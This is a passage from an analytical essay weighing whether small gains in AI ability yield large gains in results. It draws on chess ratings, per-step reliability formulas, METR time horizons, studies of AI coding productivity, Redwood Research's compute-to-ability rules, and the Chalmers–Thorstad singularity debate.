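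Grace also considered why general AI might be different. Her most specific suggestion was that brains may gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Brain size has a standard deviation (SD) of about 10 per cent, so doubling it is an increase of about seven SDs. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so this would raise intelligence by roughly two SDs. If intelligence accounts for half of chess ability, and one SD of chess ability is about 300 Elo points, doubling a brain's size would add about 300 points.

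On those numbers, a brain-like system would need fewer than five doublings to get from an average player's 1,500 to Carlsen's 2,882, while a chess program would need between 23 and 46. Grace called the correlations problematic. They come from people whose brains differ in size by a few standard deviations at most, and they may not hold for a brain twice the normal size. Even if they do, five doublings means about thirty times as much hardware, which is a modest increase only because hardware use is growing so fast today.

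The programming results are the best evidence for the claim. If a modest improvement means a year of normal progress, one took AI from the level of a typical competitor to first place at the ICPC. But the increase in computing power over that year wasn't modest. OpenAI says it used about ten times as much to train o3 to reason as it had for o1, the model before it.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 support a different version of the claim, in which the modest improvement is a small change in design. Preserving Astra's reasoning between moves raised its score at maximum effort from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent without any change to the model. This works only when a system has a single weakness that is easy to fix, like the broken fuel tank in Grace's slow rocket car. Nobody found such a weakness in chess programs in 49 years.

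All of the crossings took far longer than Alexander's single day. OpenAI announced o1-preview and o3 while its models were rising from average to first place, so anyone who followed the ratings could anticipate the result. Yudkowsky said in a 2023 interview that GPT-4 was staying near human level for longer than he had pictured. He explained that he had found it easier to imagine a machine with every ability than one with only some of them.

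## Do small gains in ability produce large gains in results?

Small gains in ability can produce large gains in results, especially on long tasks where a single mistake ruins the whole result. They make much less difference when something other than ability limits the results. If Wechsler was right about geniuses, people differ only slightly in ability but enormously in what they produce, and an AI slightly more able than the best human might achieve far more than any human has.

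### Long tasks and rare mistakes

Suppose an AI agent has to complete a chain of steps and gets each one right with probability *p*. Its chance of getting through *n* steps without a mistake is *p*^*n*. To find the length at which this chance falls to 50 per cent, we set *p*^*n* equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

At 99 per cent reliability, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

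| Reliability per step | Mistakes per 10,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 50 | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 99% |

An agent that raises its success rate on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent can handle tasks ten times as long. A much larger improvement, from 50 to 60 per cent, only raises the length from 1 step to 1.4.

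An agent that goes from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy makes a tenth as many mistakes, which isn't a small improvement. The tenfold increase in task length is in proportion to that reduction.

Suppose the average adult is 99 per cent reliable at some kind of step and the best human is 99.9 per cent reliable. An AI that improved from 99 to 99.95 per cent could complete chains twice as long as the best human's. It would have to eliminate 19 out of every 20 mistakes, and we can't tell from the formula how hard that would be.

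The formula assumes that the agent is equally reliable at every step, whatever happened before, and that it never recovers from a mistake. But recovering from mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes, is effectively 99.9 per cent reliable. It can handle 693 steps instead of 69, even though it makes mistakes just as often. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* rarely checked their own work, so more checking might improve their results a lot.

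### Testing the formula on a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that AI progress can look slower than it is. An agent that keeps halving its mistakes might go from 99 to 99.5 per cent on a test of short questions, then to 99.75 and 99.875. Its scores seem to level off, but the length of task it can complete doubles each time.

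One experiment tested the idea on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of still being correct after 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent per step would give a 50 per cent chance, but the model's first-step accuracy was higher than that, so it must have become less reliable as it went along.

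Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes lead it to make more. They replaced some of the correct totals in the record of each model's earlier answers with wrong ones, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was. Larger models did better with a long record, but errors in it still made them less accurate, possibly because they had learned to continue a text in the style in which it began.

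This problem disappeared in models trained to reason before answering. The researchers then tested how many additions leading models could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent success. If the reliability per step stays constant, we can calculate it from their results by using ln 0.8 in place of ln 0.5.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
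| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro with an advantage of less than 0.2 percentage points per step.

A change in training can have a similar effect. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, a version of it trained to reason, completed over 100. This looks like one of Yudkowsky's engine tweaks, except that R1 also uses far more computation per answer.

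Adding numbers is much simpler than real work. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In real work, an agent may have several good plans to choose from and can often undo a mistake.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

METR, a research organisation that measures AI by the length of task it can complete, has tested agents on more realistic work, mostly in software. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple rule fits METR's early results fairly well: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

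An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. It would complete 80 per cent of 19-minute tasks and 99 per cent of 52-second tasks. Halving its failure rate per minute would double all these lengths. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80 per cent success rate on 15-minute tasks. Ord's rule gives 19 minutes for the 80 per cent level, which is within the margin of error.

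Human testers didn't fit the rule in METR's data. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and at over 20 per cent of those that take 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4 per cent. (Ord's paper gives 6.25 per cent, which contradicts his own rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.) People may be better than AI models at repairing earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the figures may combine strong and weak testers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

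Ord has since changed his mind about AI agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who used a more flexible formula:

Chance of success on a task of length *t* = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

The overall length of task that an agent can manage depends on *s*, while *k* describes how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

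The effect of a gain in reliability depends on *k*. If an improvement halves the failure rate throughout a task, the length of task that the agent can manage grows by a factor of 2^(1/*k*). That factor is 2 if *k* is 1, and about 3.2 if *k* is 0.6. With the lower value, small gains in reliability would increase the manageable length by even more than the basic formula suggests.

However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves alone are not enough to infer this. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Agents fail the hard ones early, so the failure rate appears to fall with length even if it is constant or rising within every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how much tasks differ. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at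 about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its errors were independent, it would have always succeeded or always failed at far fewer tasks.

Zhao used repeated attempts at the same task to separate the two effects. For five leading models in METR's original data, the results suggested a *k* above 1, which would mean that the risk of failure grows as a task goes on. On METR's newer data, the result depended on how the human times were obtained. Zhao also calculates that another team's averages imply a *k* of about 1.6, in which case halving the failure rate would let a model handle tasks only 1.5 times as long.

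All these estimates rest on assumptions we can't verify with the data. Depending on which assumption we use, the same gain in reliability lets an agent complete tasks 1.5 times or 3.2 times as long.

### Why time horizons struggle with the newest models

METR calls the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time its 50 per cent time horizon. To estimate it, METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, runs the agent about six times on each one and fits a curve to the results. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these 50 per cent horizons:

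| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, as METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The curve is accurate only if the task set includes plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

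In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete still doubles every 3.6 months.

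For the update, METR also tested models' judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a week on programming tasks therefore doesn't extend to all work that takes people a week.

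Much useful work requires 99 per cent reliability, which is even harder to measure. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that two formulas that fit the existing data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

AI also seems to do worse in real jobs than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures from inside AI companies to estimate 80 per cent horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours. Part of the gap comes from METR timing people who are new to each task, when an employee who knows the project might finish several times faster. Naam thinks this could account for a factor of up to ten, but the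 gaps he finds are 33-fold and 41-fold. The OpenAI figure includes his own correction for unclear or impossible requests, so it isn't a direct measurement.

### Thresholds and contests

Results can also jump when a task requires a minimum level of ability. A system just below that level fails, one just above it succeeds, and further ability adds little. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests this is partly why GPT-4 could easily do some tasks that GPT-3 couldn't do at all.

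The article also describes how differences in skill multiply within a project. A weak programmer might choose a plan with twice as many steps and take twice as long on each, so the whole project takes four times as long. A project with five layers of planning could take 32 times as long if each layer doubled the work.

A well-known puzzle shows what a better plan is worth. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour. A fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. We could calculate the length of each of the fly's trips and add up an infinite series. Or we could notice that the cyclists meet after one hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Someone who doesn't spot the short route and can't sum a series gets no answer at all. (The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly gave the right answer at once and then said he had summed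 the series.)

When ability crosses a task's threshold, that task goes from impossible to easy, but different tasks have different thresholds. If the thresholds are spread evenly across the scale of ability, each small gain lets AI do a few more tasks, and overall progress looks smooth. A small gain would greatly improve results only if many thresholds lay close together just above the level of the best human. Nobody knows whether they do. *Second Thoughts* predicts that AI will move from easier to harder tasks over years.

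Contests also exaggerate small differences in ability. A chess player rated 35 Elo points above an opponent should win about 55 per cent of games, if we ignore draws. That player would win a 101-game match about 84 per cent of the time, and a 1,001-game match about 99.9 per cent of the time. If the winner of each match takes the whole prize, the slightly better player will earn nearly all the money when matches are long.

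In much of economic life, a small lead can bring a large reward. For example, one inventor gets the patent even if a rival was only a week behind. But the reward is a poor measure of what the winner contributed, because without the winner, the world would have had the invention a week later. A lead gained by using AI also disappears if rivals can use the same AI.

### The argument from Einstein

A 2024 online essay used Einstein's career to argue that small gains in intelligence can have enormous effects near the top of the human range. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in packets, explained why tiny particles jitter in water, and published special relativity and *E* = *mc*². He later developed general relativity. Many physicists rejected his theory of light for years. Robert Millikan's experiments confirmed its predictions, but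 he still insisted it had no sound basis.

The essay argues that Einstein made key discoveries much faster than the rest of theoretical physics combined, although the field included many of the cleverest people alive. His brain was similar to theirs in size, structure and amount of experience. If such a small difference between brains can produce such a large difference in results, a small improvement to an AI at Einstein's level might also produce a large gain. The essay warns AI researchers to expect abilities to "rapidly cascade" around that level.

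The normal curve gives some support to the idea that Einstein's lead was small. Among two billion people, the most able would typically be only about 0.15 SDs, or roughly two IQ points, ahead of the second. But the curve may not be accurate at that extreme, and Einstein wasn't necessarily the most able person of his time.

Luck may account for part of Einstein's success. If a dozen equally able physicists each try a different approach, one may happen to choose the right one, and historians will remember that person as a genius. But luck alone is a poor explanation for his several breakthroughs on different subjects in one year. Timing probably helped too. Max Planck had already found the formula for the light that hot objects give off, and Einstein took its strange implications more seriously than Planck did.

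Critics also point out that physics now has far more researchers than in 1905, many of them extremely clever, but no comparable run of discoveries. Perhaps Einstein's generation made the easy ones, and someone like him would achieve much less today. A defender of the essay could reply that easy discoveries remain, but few scientists will spend years on an unfashionable idea. If so, Einstein's success depended on character and culture as well as intelligence. One commenter suspected that he wasn't much better at mathematics than the average physicist and stood out for his imagination.

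Being first also makes a small lead look large. A physicist who would have found special relativity in 1907, two years after Einstein, gets no credit for it, so a two-year lead looks like the difference between a great discovery and none. Second Thoughts reports a view among physicists that someone else would eventually have found special relativity, because experiments were pointing towards it. General relativity is better evidence for the essay, because no observation at the time required it and the world might have waited much longer for it without Einstein.

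Even if all these objections fail, Einstein's brain may be a bad model for AI. Evolution didn't select people for abstract physics, so most brains may be badly tuned for it, and a few lucky changes could make a huge difference. AI developers already tune their systems for mathematics and science, so they may have already made the kind of easy improvements that made Einstein exceptional.

### The same model in different units

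Einstein's lead over other physicists could have been small, with discoveries rising steeply with ability. It could also have been large, with discoveries rising in proportion to ability. These sound like rival theories, but they can be the same theory in different units, as in this invented example:

| | Ability, narrow scale | Ability, wide scale | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary physicist | 100 | 1 | 1 |
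| Leading physicist | 102 | 10 | 10 |
| Einstein | 104 | 100 | 100 |

On the narrow scale, Einstein's ability is 4 per cent above an ordinary physicist's, and discoveries increase tenfold with every two points. On the wide scale, he is 100 times as able and makes 100 times as many discoveries. We can convert either scale into the other, as we could with the two versions of Epoch's index, so we couldn't determine which scale is right from any amount of evidence about these three physicists.

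The two descriptions lead to different predictions about what happens beyond Einstein. Suppose an AI takes two years to get from the leading physicist's level to Einstein's. If it keeps improving steadily on the narrow scale, it gains another two points in the next two years and makes 1,000 discoveries. If it keeps improving steadily on the wide scale, it gains 45 points a year and needs 20 years to reach 1,000. Both predictions would fail if discoveries levelled off above Einstein because the remaining ones were too hard. Only results from beyond the human range could show which prediction, if either, is right.

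The claim that small gains have large effects is meaningless until we know how to measure "small" without looking at the results. The essay about Einstein tries to do this by comparing brains, but Grace's example of rocket cars shows that the similarity of two designs is a poor guide to how much work it takes to get from one to the other. Computing power, money and research time are better measures for predicting AI, because developers have to spend them to get the improvement.

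### When something else holds the work back

The best evidence that large gains in one ability can have small effects comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar people one year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code, to agents that work on their own. These are the estimated effects of using all of them:

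| What the developer produces | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had gone up across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't. The extra apps may be of low quality, or users may need time to find them.

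The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide when a product is ready. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero they would be like left and right shoes, where having more of one is useless without more of the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how strong the effect is:

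Output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and so does an unlimited amount. To raise output further, people would have to do more reviewing or the AI would have to take over the reviewing.

The study has weaknesses. Developers chose when to adopt AI, perhaps because they were about to start a busy project, although the researchers matched them with others who had been equally active. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. Lines of code are a poor measure of an AI's ability, since a less able system might write more of them.

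Older measurements support the same conclusion. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* puts the resulting gain in productivity at 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. A 2025 randomised trial cited by Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive. METR (2026) considers its latest trial results unreliable because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR believes that the results therefore understate the benefit, and that AI speeds developers up more than it used to.

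Bottlenecks and the reliability formula both depend on work having many stages. If a project has ten stages, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the project succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Making one stage perfect raises this only to 39 per cent, but making all ten 99 per cent reliable raises it to 90 per cent. A small improvement can therefore have a large effect if it applies to everything the work requires. An AI with uneven skills benefits much less from improving its best skills than from improving its worst.

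Some limits would remain even if an AI could do every stage itself. Second Thoughts gives the example of a customer support agent, who can't hold a conversation faster than the customer does. The article doesn't predict whether a superintelligent AI would speed up AI research by a factor of three or a thousand, because experiments take computing time no matter how clever the researcher is.

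## How much more compute would carry AI from average to far above the best human?

Getting from the average adult's level to the best human's might take about 180,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). This estimate extrapolates a rule of thumb from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, across the whole human range. At the current rate of growth, that increase would take about five years. Some evidence suggests faster gains, which would shorten this to one to three years.

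### Two rules of thumb

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates how much AI would improve in the first year after it takes over all the research at an AI company. The median guess is a million-fold increase in effective compute, or six tenfold steps. A company can use this increase to run more copies of its AI, run them faster or make them more capable. Redwood picks one plausible mix, in which each tenfold step triples the number of copies and makes each copy more capable and 1.25 times as fast. Redwood gives two rules for estimating the gain in capability.

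Under the rank rule, each step improves the AI's place in a profession by a factor of 20. An AI as good as the 2,000th best software engineer would rise to 100th place, and then to fifth. To extend the scale beyond first place, Redwood imagines extra Earths. One step up from first place would make the AI as good as the best engineer from 20 Earths, and a second step would make it as good as the best from 400.

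Under the SD rule, each step adds about 1.2 standard deviations, measured among people in a profession. Redwood calls this "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

The two rules treat the top of the range very differently. In a profession of two million people with normally distributed ability, each SD is worth more places than the last:

| SDs above the median | Rank | Improvement in rank over the row above |
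|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 | 317,000 | 3 times |
| 2 | 45,500 | 7 times |
| 3 | 2,700 | 17 times |
| 4 | 63 | 43 times |
| 5 | Best of about 2 Earths | 110 times |
| 6 | Best of about 500 Earths | 290 times |
| 7 | Best of about 400,000 Earths | 770 times |

The rank rule and the SD rule agree for someone about 1.5 SDs above the median, where a gain of 1.2 SDs improves rank about 20-fold. Higher up, the SD rule predicts much faster progress, with a step from 4.8 to 6 SDs improving rank about 800-fold. After *n* steps from the median, the share of people ahead of the AI shrinks in proportion to 20^(−*n*) under the rank rule, but roughly in proportion to e^(−(1.2*n*)²/2) under the SD rule. Because *n* is squared in the SD rule, each step cuts the share by a larger factor than the last.

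The difference between the two rules is enormous after Redwood's six steps. Redwood assumes that AI starts slightly below the best humans, at about 10th place in AI research and 100th in similar fields. In those similar fields, the rank rule makes it as good as the best person from about 640,000 Earths. The SD rule puts it about 6 SDs above the best human, or 11 above the median, and it would take a 22-digit number of Earths to produce such a person. Redwood doesn't mean this literally, because human variation probably doesn't extend beyond 7 to 9 SDs.

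Redwood prefers the SD rule overall, but thinks the rank rule may be more accurate among top humans, because AI has crossed that range more slowly than the SD rule predicts. Above the human range, Redwood thinks the rank rule predicts progress that is too slow. In Go, for example, the best program a developer could build today might have 1,000 to 100 million times as much effective compute (three to eight tenfold steps) as the first program to beat the best human. Redwood thinks today's program would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank rule, it would match the best player from only 8,000 Earths after three steps, but from 26 billion after eight. The example therefore counts against the rank rule only if the true number of steps is below about seven.

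### The evidence for 1.2 SDs

Part of the evidence comes from exams that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took. Redwood converted their percentiles into SDs and found that GPT-4 was ahead by an average of 1.2 SDs: 0.5 on the SAT (for American university entrance), 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE (for graduate school), 1.2 on the LSAT (for law school), and 1.9 on a calculus exam. Redwood estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so this suggests a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute.

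People who take the LSAT want to become lawyers, and they probably vary less in ability than adults in general. If so, one SD among them is a smaller difference in ability than one SD among all adults, and a tenfold increase in compute would move AI up less within the adult range than these figures suggest.

OpenAI's reasoning models point to a similar number. Redwood finds that scores on Codeforces and on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose by about one SD from o1-preview to o1 and by about one more from o1 to o3. OpenAI's own Codeforces percentiles support this, with a rise of 2.6 SDs from o1-preview to o3, or 1.3 per model. Compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3, and Redwood guesses that it also did from o1-preview to o1. But this was only the compute used to train the models to reason, which is one part of their training. While that part is small, multiplying it by ten costs a company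 far less than multiplying the whole by ten.

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, improved faster. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best. Redwood counts this as roughly 1.9 SDs for 2.7 times the compute, or more than 4 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. But a single training run can make progress look too fast, and a larger version of the program needed more compute to reach the same levels. Redwood estimates 2 to 4 SDs per tenfold increase, and perhaps only 1 if the program can't search ahead while it plays.

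The highest estimate is based on human brain size. Redwood takes one SD of brain size to be about 12 per cent of volume, so a brain ten times as large would be about 20 SDs bigger. In people, each SD of brain size goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ, and 20 × 0.3 gives 6 SDs of IQ. If developers also have to increase the training data in proportion to model size, ten times the compute is enough to train a model only about three times as large, and the estimate falls to 3 SDs. Redwood's range for this method is 2 to 6 SDs.

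Like Grace's estimate for chess, this one is an extrapolation, and it goes far beyond the range of human brain sizes. The correlation between brain size and IQ may also have other causes, since ageing shrinks the brain and lowers IQ, and harmful mutations may do the same. Redwood gives more weight to the record of AI systems but expects AI to move closer to the brain's steeper curve once it is well beyond human level.

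### From the average adult to the best human

Suppose an AI is exactly at the average adult's level on some task, and human ability at that task follows the normal curve. At 1.2 SDs per step, it would progress like this:

| Tenfold steps | Increase in effective compute | SDs above average | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 10 times | 1.2 | 1 in 9 |
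| 2 | 100 times | 2.4 | 1 in 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 3.6 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 4 | 10,000 times | 4.8 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 5 | 100,000 times | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |
| 5.3 | 180,000 times | 6.3 | The best of 8 billion |

The first step takes AI to the 88th percentile, where about one adult in nine is still better. Progress is slower under the rank rule, which Redwood intends only for people already in the top quarter. From there, it takes just over seven steps to reach the level of the best of eight billion people.

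To convert steps into years, we need the growth rate of effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows tenfold a year, based on three trends. The computing power that a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Redwood uses a factor of 15 a year. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow only 4.5-fold a year.

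| SDs per tenfold step | Steps from average to best | Years at 10 times a year | Years at 15 times a year | Years at 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The row for 6 SDs is the most favourable to the claim because it requires only an elevenfold increase in effective compute, which currently takes about a year. Anyone who considers a year of ordinary progress a modest improvement could accept the claim on that basis. But a year is far longer than Alexander's single day. At 6 SDs per step and tenfold growth a year, AI would move from the 50th percentile to the 51st in a day and to the 69th in a month. At 1.2 SDs per step, it would reach the 54th in a month.

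The calculation also applies Redwood's rule beyond its intended use. The rule describes skilled professionals, but most adults have no skill in most professions. In a field of two million people, the best is about 5 SDs above the median, so AI would need about 4.2 steps to get from the median professional to the best. But it would first have to get from the average adult to the median professional, and Redwood's evidence doesn't show how long that takes. In law or medicine, this could be a large part of the total improvement needed.

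Redwood's mix also puts some of each gain into copies and speed. A company that cared only about ability could put the whole gain into ability and might get more than 1.2 SDs per step. But a company with many fast copies may not need the extra ability. Redwood guesses that a company whose research is fully automated could run the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, or a million researchers at human speed. Six steps later, it would have 20 million, each thinking 200 times as fast as a human. Even if each copy were only as good as the best human, that could meet a definition of superintelligence that requires outperforming large organisations.

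### Measuring in gaps between median and best

Redwood Research also describes a way to estimate AI's gain from years of progress rather than compute. Suppose AI took two years to get from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers. If AI then makes five years' worth of progress at the old rate, it should improve by a further 2.5 times that gap. Redwood puts the median employee 1.5 standard deviations (SDs) above the field's median and the best few researchers 4.5 SDs above it, so the gap is 3 SDs and the further gain is 7.5 SDs.

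This estimate is close to the 7.2 SDs given by six steps of 1.2 SDs each, but the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the estimate assumes that AI crosses the gap in two years. If it took four years, the same method would give 3.75 SDs.

Forecasters who use this method also have to allow for any help AI gave to research while it was crossing the gap. If AI crossed in one year but research was already running at three times its old speed, the crossing counts as three years of progress at the old speed, and five more such years would cover only about 1.7 gaps.

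The method works with any measure that rises smoothly through the human range, including how well a researcher uses computing power. Its main weakness is that AI doesn't develop strengths in the same order as human researchers, so "the level of the median employee" may not describe any actual system.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario AI 2027, defines superintelligence by comparing two gaps. On virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between the AI and the best humans must be "2x greater" than the gap between the best humans and the median professional. By this definition, an AI that has just passed the best human has covered only a third of the distance from the median professional to superintelligence.

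AI Futures doesn't express its definition in SDs, but Redwood's rule gives an idea of the distances in a field of two million people:

| Level | SDs above the median professional | Tenfold steps from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Median professional | 0 | 0 |
| Best professional | 5 | 4.2 |
| Redwood's AI after its six steps | 11 | 9.2 |
| Superintelligence as AI Futures defines it | 15 | 12.5 |

If compute grew tenfold a year, the last 8.3 tenfold steps would take more than eight years. A wider human range would also put superintelligence further away, because its definition uses that range as the unit.

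AI Futures nevertheless considers a much faster transition quite likely. Its forecaster Eli Lifland gives a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of AI replacing a company's whole coding staff, and a 60 per cent chance within three years. These odds depend heavily on how fast AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, he reports that replacing a colleague's estimate of this rate, 3.0, with his own, 2.1, lengthens the colleague's forecast from 1 year to 1.75 years. Forecasts like these assume that AI will speed up its own development.

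### Does each gain produce an equal gain?

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the most careful version of the argument that AI will far surpass human intelligence. He divides the path to superintelligence into three stages: AI that equals the average human, AI that exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

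Chalmers's argument for getting from average to best requires only that people create human-level AI by a method they can easily improve, so it works even if the human range is wide. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't such a method, because, as he points out, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Copying a human brain into a computer isn't one either, since a more exact copy wouldn't be more intelligent. Machine learning probably is such a method, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers expects AI to pass the best human "soon after" it matches the average one, by which he means within decades, so a gap of five years would easily fit his prediction.

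For the path beyond the best human, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI can design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, 49 generations produce a hundredfold gain. Chalmers also considers a case where the gains keep halving, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 per cent.

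These percentages only make sense on a scale with a true zero, which IQ and standard deviations lack. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he limits it to scales that match our intuitive sense of intelligence. He also gives a version that doesn't refer to intelligence. It requires only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about.

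As evidence for the thesis, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the two differed relatively little in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad (*Against the singularity hypothesis*, 2024) replies that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains will stay proportionate through many generations. Thorstad also argues that intelligence and design ability are different, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Finally, Thorstad sees no reason to call the difference between Turing and an average person small. This last objection applies equally to the argument from Einstein.

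Thorstad also gives general reasons to expect the gains to shrink. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field matures. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies spent far more on research. Bottlenecks also limit the gains. If a process has ten equally long parts and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast.

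His other main point is that large increases in computing power have produced much smaller improvements in performance. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, which found that exponential growth in computing power led only to linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

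The SD rule predicts this pattern, because each tenfold increase in compute adds the same 1.2 SDs. Ability rises in a straight line while compute grows exponentially. Thorstad and Redwood therefore agree about the pattern but draw very different conclusions from it. Straight-line growth is enough to take AI from average to the level of the best human in about five tenfold increases. Thorstad argues against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His objections are therefore much stronger against AI getting far above the human range than against AI passing the best human.

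### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

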